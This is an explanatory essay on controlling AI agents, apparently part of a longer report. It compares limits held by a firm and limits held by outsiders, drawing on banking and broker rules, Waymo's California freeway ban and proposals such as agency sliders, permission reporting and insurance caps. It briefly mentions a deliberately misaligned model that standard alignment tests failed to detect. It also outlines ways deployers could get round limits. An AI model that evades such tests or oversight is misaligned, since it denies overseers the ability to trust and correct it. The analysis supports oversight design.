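In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safeguards could catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. Anthropic had already argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development, The Decoder reported. By August, the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing" for what they wanted, Axios reported.

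Anthropic's objection to pausing alone doesn't apply to a joint slowdown, which would leave both firms better off in the two-firm game. But the companies compete for customers, so an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The leaders might also gain, since a slowdown that bound everyone could protect their lead.

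OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements that are based on what models can do and would bind OpenAI along with everyone else. In the meantime, it supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, and proposes to develop voluntary standards with other leading companies.

Slower development would not necessarily lower any agent's cap. A company less afraid of falling behind might restore approvals it had dropped to save time, but it might just as easily train fewer models and give its agents more freedom in the remaining research. Anthropic expects its published measurements to change if the companies coordinate. An agreement between them could cover agents' caps as well as training only if each company knew what the others allow their agents to do. At present, no one outside a company can look up even how much computing power its agents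 control.

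## What happens when the firm or an outsider holds the limit

Banks have put numerical limits on risky activity for much longer than firms have run AI agents. The bank that profited from the activity held some of those limits and someone else held others, so their history helps show how much it matters who holds a limit.

### JPMorgan's limits on its own traders

In 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the events from the bank's emails and risk reports. Like a firm deploying an AI agent, the bank set its traders' limits, could change them, and hoped to profit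 from the trades the limits restricted.

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In the first three months of 2012, the office's portfolio of credit derivatives grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered.

The bank measured the risk in several ways and had a limit for each. One was value at risk, which here meant the daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on only about one day in twenty. In January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limit from $125 million to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

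At the end of January, the Chief Investment Office began calculating value at risk with a new model. Its measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders still held the same positions. Value at risk scales with position size if the mix of positions stays the same, so the traders could now hold about twice as much without reaching the limit. The bank later found errors in the model and stopped using it in May.

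Another limit capped how much the portfolio could lose if the cost of insuring against defaults rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded this limit in January and was more than 1,000% over it in mid-April. Risk staff dismissed the limit as outdated and worked on a replacement, while the traders kept their positions. From January to April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, about four times per trading day. Another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager called the figures "garbage".

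The bank had thus loosened its limits in three ways, each of which is also open to the deployer of an agent.

| What changes | At JPMorgan | With a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The number | The bank raises its value-at-risk limit from $125 million to $140 million | The firm raises the monthly budget from $1,000 to $8,000 |
| The measure | A new model halves the measured risk of the same positions | Orders from existing suppliers no longer count toward the budget |
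| The response to a breach | Managers call a limit outdated and leave the positions alone | An order over budget triggers an email instead of a refusal |

Someone who checked only the size of JPMorgan's risk limit would have seen the 12% increase in January and missed the much larger effect of the new risk model. A limit that only alerts a manager is also weaker than the spending limit on an agent's card, which blocks the purchase. JPMorgan's traders could keep trading after a breach unless a manager told them to stop.

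The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had much of this information, because it received reports that showed breaches and the effect of the new model. According to the subcommittee, it did not follow up on them, and did not notice when some monthly reports from the bank stopped arriving. The regulator had the authority to question the bank, but the arrangement did not require it to act when a limit failed.

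JPMorgan bore most of the trading loss itself, so a low harm share cannot explain why it did not hold to its limits. The managers responsible may have wanted to wait for the market to recover rather than admit a loss, much like the manager who keeps extending an agent's budget to finish a database. The Senate does not investigate banks whose limits work, so this is an extreme case that shows how a firm-held limit can fail but not how often that happens.

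### Moving the limit from the trader to the broker

Trading firms often send orders to a US stock exchange through a broker that is a member. The orders carry the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for them. By 2010, some brokers were letting clients send orders straight to the exchange without checking them first, an arrangement called "naked" access. Some relied on the client's assurance that it had its own controls.

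The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, thought this too dangerous now that computers did so much of the trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Nobody can review orders at that speed, so the limit has to apply before the orders reach the market.

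The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls designed to reject orders that would take a client over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may delegate some legal checks to a client that is itself a registered broker and better placed to do them, but it must keep control of the financial limits. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

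If payments for agents worked this way, the company that issues the dental firm's card would set a maximum that the office manager could not edit. But the deployer can loosen or remove Stripe's current controls.

#### When the client reaches its limit

The rule gives control of the limit to a broker, whose incentives are mixed. The broker can lose money if a client cannot pay for its trades, but it earns more in commissions when the client trades more.

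On October 25, 2012, a trader at Rochdale Securities, a small brokerage, placed orders for about $525 million of Apple stock. Rochdale traded through Morgan Stanley, which had limited it to $200 million a day. According to the SEC, Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk raised the limit to $500 million and later to $750 million without properly checking whether the increases were justified. Morgan Stanley's written procedures gave the desk no reasonable guidance on when to raise a client's limit.

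The trader was using the orders to commit a fraud. Rochdale lost $5.3 million and went out of business, according to Fox News' *Morgan Stanley paying 4M to settle SEC charges*. The client could not change its own limit, but the broker nearly quadrupled it within a day, so the limit failed to stop the fraud.

Still, the rule changed what happened afterwards. Morgan Stanley had broken the law by raising the limit without adequate checks, and it paid a $4 million penalty and updated its procedures. The dental firm breaks no rule when it raises its agent's budget from $1,000 to $8,000 and forgets to lower it.

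#### Limits too high to matter

The market access rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but does not specify what they should be. Merrill Lynch, another large broker, allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or 63 days of normal trading, in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some of its other trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares.

According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the result was at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, when erroneous orders got past Merrill's controls. Two companies' share prices briefly fell by 99%. After the SEC began to investigate, Merrill cut the 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares. It paid a $12.5 million penalty, then the largest under the rule.

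SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* adds that senior managers of the business units had chosen many of the thresholds. Those units made their money from trading, so the people who controlled the limits within the broker were much like those who controlled them at JPMorgan. A law that requires a cap on agents but lets the deployer choose the number could have the same weakness, since a dental firm could comply by setting a cap of $1 million a month.

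#### When the broker's own software fails

The rule offers less protection when the broker is at fault, because the firm that causes the problem also holds the limit. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a large broker, installed new trading code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some orders triggered a defective function that the firm had left in its system for years. In 45 minutes, the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

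Knight had capital limits, but the SEC (2013) found that the account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure, so those controls did not cover the trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, and nobody acted on them. A limit on an agent can fail as Knight's exposure controls did if the agent opens a cloud account that the firm's budget software does not track.

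The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. For a fault like this, the loss gives a firm a much stronger reason to be careful than the fine does. The fine matters more in a case like Merrill's, where other investors may bear much of the damage.

Examiners at FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, still find brokers setting unreasonable limits for clients. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 summary of such findings, also criticizes brokers that let a trading venue set their thresholds without their involvement. An outsider's limit is of little use if the outsider lets a third party set it and does not understand how it works.

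The penalties show only where the rule failed, not how many bad orders brokers have blocked since 2011, and blocked orders rarely make the news. The rule did at least outlaw naked access, and it gave the SEC grounds to act against Merrill over its limits before any one of Merrill's errors had cost as much as Knight's.

### California takes Waymo off its freeways

Brokers have a commercial interest in their clients' activity, but a state agency that licenses driverless cars does not earn more when the cars drive more. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

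Waymo both develops and deploys the AI system that drives its cars. It expands where they can drive in stages, much as graduated autonomy recommends, starting with trials on closed courses and then testing on public roads in phases. It had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

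The DMV acted after two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone closed to traffic. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that cars had repeatedly entered construction zones even after corrective measures and earlier restrictions. The DMV concluded that the cars were an imminent hazard to the public.

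The bar took effect on November 11, and the DMV announced it six days later. It covers both Waymo's permit to carry passengers and its permit for driverless tests, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the bar stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore cannot restore its own access by deciding that a software update has fixed them.

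Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply, saying it wanted to evaluate the cars' performance. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 because of safety problems. So the deployer had lowered its own cap before, and this time it went further than the regulator required. A regulator's threat of wider action may have made that decision easier, but Waymo also has its reputation to protect.

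#### The safety record on the other side

Waymo can cite a strong safety record to argue against the restriction. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo also said that the construction-zone incident caused no collision or injury.

If a trip with a human driver replaced every canceled freeway ride, and these averages applied to those trips, we would expect more than five times as many injury crashes on them. A restriction that an outsider imposes to prevent one kind of failure can therefore cause more harm of another kind.

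The averages may not apply, though, because they cover all of Waymo's driving and the cars had access to freeways in only some places. A fleet can also be much safer than human drivers overall and still have one dangerous weakness, such as misreading lane closures in work zones. The DMV restricted only the setting where the failures had occurred and left Waymo's city service alone. A firm that trusts an agent with one kind of work at a time should raise and lower the agent's caps in the same way.

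The DMV's incentives are also biased. If a car kills a road worker, people will ask why the agency allowed it on the freeway. Nobody can identify the passengers who would have been safer in a driverless car. A regulator that is blamed for visible accidents but gets no credit for prevented ones may keep a limit too low for too long.

California also had the advantage that anyone on the freeway could see the cars, and another driver filmed one of them trying to pass the patrol. Regulators of most agents would lack this advantage because the public can't see when an agent gains, for example, permission to export a patient database.

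### A government withdraws two models

The US government imposed a much blunter limit on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

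An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to leading models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Anthropic can revise its own Responsible Scaling Policy, but it could not overrule the Commerce Department.

The episode shows that an outsider can take a powerful model away from thousands of deployers almost at once. It is weaker evidence about caps on agents. A deployer whose agent ran on one of the two models could switch to another model and keep the same budget, passwords and email account. In the earlier notation, the government reduced f(c), the harm an agent can do at cap c, without changing c. Its action also affected careful and careless deployers equally, including any that used the models only to read documents.

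When government officials can act without fixed criteria, a company may not know what would lead them to withdraw a model or restore it, so it cannot easily fix the problem in advance. Officials can also relax a limit for a company they favor. The dates alone do not show whether safety, politics or new information led to the models' return.

### Proposals for limits on agents

Researchers have suggested several ways for outsiders to restrain the deployers of AI agents. The table compares three of them.

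| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What they can observe | What they gain or lose by relaxing it | How a deployer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ceiling on agency | Legislators or a regulator | Test results, and the model's internal workings if the developer gives access | Less pressure from industry, but more blame after a disaster | Use a model without the controls |
| Reporting of permissions | A government that acts on the reports | Whatever companies have to disclose | Less paperwork, but later warning | Redefine what counts as an agent or an approval |
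| Insurance conditions | The insurer | Application forms, audits and any logs the policy requires | More customers now, but more claims later | Go without insurance, or raise the cap after the policy starts |

#### A legal ceiling on agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose that regulators limit agency itself, which they treat as separate from intelligence and divide into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a person. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal after setbacks.

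To measure these dimensions, researchers would train a simple program called a probe to recognize each one in the numbers a model computes internally. A second probe would supply a direction for shifting those numbers, and software would keep shifting them until the first probe showed the desired level. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". Other researchers have used similar probes to adjust what a chatbot assumes about its user, such as age or education.

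Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive fields, and forbid developing or deploying systems above a maximum level. Boddy and Joseph compare this maximum to an emission standard. They argue that a control inside the model is harder to deceive than one that checks only its outputs.

Their short paper presents no experiments with the sliders, and they write that the approach still needs testing across fields and types of agent. Even if the probes worked perfectly, they would measure only the model, not the rest of the system. Suppose a model scores low on goal persistence and stops after one failed attempt. A deployer could write a few lines of code that send it the task again after every failure. The system would then be persistent, although the probe's reading would be the same.

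A ceiling on agency also wouldn't replace a cap on resources, because an agent with no persistence at all can delete a database with its first command. A developer can give a regulator access to a model's internal workings, but many deployers only rent the model over the internet and cannot inspect or adjust those workings. Deployers who download an open model can do both, so they could also remove the sliders.

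Legislators could instead put a ceiling directly on what an agent may do without a person, for example by barring payments above $10,000. That would be cruder but much easier to check, because a bank or card company already sees every payment. Deployers might respond by splitting a large payment into several small ones. The market access rule deals with this by making each broker add up a client's orders, but a client with two brokers still has two limits. A ceiling on agents' payments would need a way to add up spending across every card and bank the deployer uses.

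#### Reports on what agents may do

An outsider must be able to see a limit in order to hold it. Pistillo and colleagues want a reporting standard under which AI companies would tell the government how much reviewing and decision-making they leave to agents. Companies could report directly to officials or include the information in documents that state and federal laws already require or may soon require. Pistillo and colleagues argue that officials need this information before they can use stronger measures, such as plans for containing an agent or emergency orders.

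Permissions are worth reporting alongside test results because alignment tests can miss a misaligned model. Pistillo and colleagues mention "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests failed to distinguish such models from the ones in normal use. When tests can't show an outsider whether an agent is trustworthy, a report of its permissions can still show what the agent would be able to do if it were not.

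But JPMorgan's regulator also had reports. A reporting rule would do more if certain changes automatically triggered a review, such as doubling the computing power a company's agents control or removing a required approval for training runs. The responsible official would then have to explain any decision not to act.

Companies could also keep their figures steady by changing what they measure. One might report that a person approves 90% of its agents' important decisions, then reclassify half of those decisions as routine and let the agents make them alone. To catch this, the government could require a company that changes a measure to report both the old and new versions for a year. At JPMorgan, reporting both would have shown that risk had halved only under the new model.

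How often the firm reports also matters. A firm that raises an agent's monthly budget by 50% every quarter and reports once a year can go from $1,000 to more than $5,000 a month before anyone outside hears of it. Annual reports would be adequate for slow changes at a dental firm, but hardly for a company like Anthropic, where agents took over research quickly in 2026.

The proposal applies to the companies that build the most advanced models. If it covered every deployer, officials would receive too many reports about small purchasing budgets. A narrower duty could cover only permissions that put outsiders at serious risk, such as access to medical records or industrial controls.

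#### Conditions in an insurance policy

Insurers could restrain deployers without a new regulator. Boddy and Joseph suggest that premiums should rise with an agent's measured agency and the sensitivity of its work, and that the government should set a minimum level of cover. They cite car insurers, who pushed for safety features such as airbags.

An insurance policy can also set a cap. An insurer might cover the dental firm only while its agent's purchase limit stays below $5,000 and a person approves every email that contains patient data. The office manager could still change the settings, but the firm would lose its cover. That loss matters only if the firm wants the insurance or needs it by law, and if the insurer finds out about the change. A policy could require the firm's software to notify the insurer whenever someone raises a limit.

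But if the insurer refuses to pay because the firm broke the policy's conditions, the patients whose records leaked may get nothing. A law could require the insurer to pay the patients first and then let it recover the money from the firm, as British law often does when a driver breaks the terms of a motor policy.

The most an insurer might have to pay limits its incentive to reduce risk. The firm in the earlier example faces a 1% yearly risk of a $50 million disaster, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that risk. If the policy pays at most $10 million, the safeguard saves the insurer only $50,000 a year on average, so the insurer has no financial reason to pay for it through a lower premium. The policy would have to cover at least $20 million for the insurer's savings to match the safeguard's cost.

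Competition can weaken the conditions too. An insurer that demands strict caps may lose customers to one that demands less, particularly while large losses are rare and neither has paid a claim. Morgan Stanley had a similar reason to accommodate Rochdale. Insurers also need past claims to set premiums, and agents' permissions and models change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

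### The costs of giving an outsider control

An outsider usually knows less about the work than the deployer does. When the dental clinic's sterilizer failed, the office manager could see at once that buying a $4,800 replacement was sensible. Suppose the clinic loses $3,000 a day while closed and an insurer takes three days to approve a higher limit. The delay costs $9,000, nearly twice the price of the replacement.

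Outside limits can allow for this if the firm can set its own budget below them. An insurer could cap the agent's spending at $10,000 a month and let the firm choose any budget up to that amount. The firm could then buy the sterilizer without asking anyone, and the insurer would know that the agent could never waste more than $10,000 in a month. The insurer would have to base the cap on the harm it is willing to cover, since a cap as high as Merrill's would protect nobody.

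For rarer emergencies, the outsider could grant an exception with an end date. FINRA expects brokers to record why they adjust a client's threshold and to make sure it returns to its earlier level after a temporary increase. If the dental firm's insurer had done the same, the $8,000 budget would have expired in August.

Outsiders are also slow to stop an agent that is causing harm. Knight's fault lasted 45 minutes, and an agent can email a stolen database in seconds. A regulator that steps in after a failure, as California's did, can only prevent later ones. Limits on fast or irreversible actions therefore have to be in place beforehand and enforced by software, as the market access rule requires. Regulators are better suited to choosing those limits and punishing firms that ignore them.

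The outsider may also come to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. Agencies depend on the industry for technical knowledge, and their staff may hope to work there later. Large deployers also have the money to shape a rule so that it suits their own systems and burdens smaller rivals. The market access rule allows the SEC to exempt any broker if it finds the exemption necessary or appropriate in the public interest. Exemptions are useful when a rule fits a firm badly, but firms can also lobby for them.

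When an outsider holds the limit, a firm that wants a higher one must persuade an official. Under the market access rule, the SEC grants an exemption by formal order, whereas JPMorgan needed only an email to raise its own limit.
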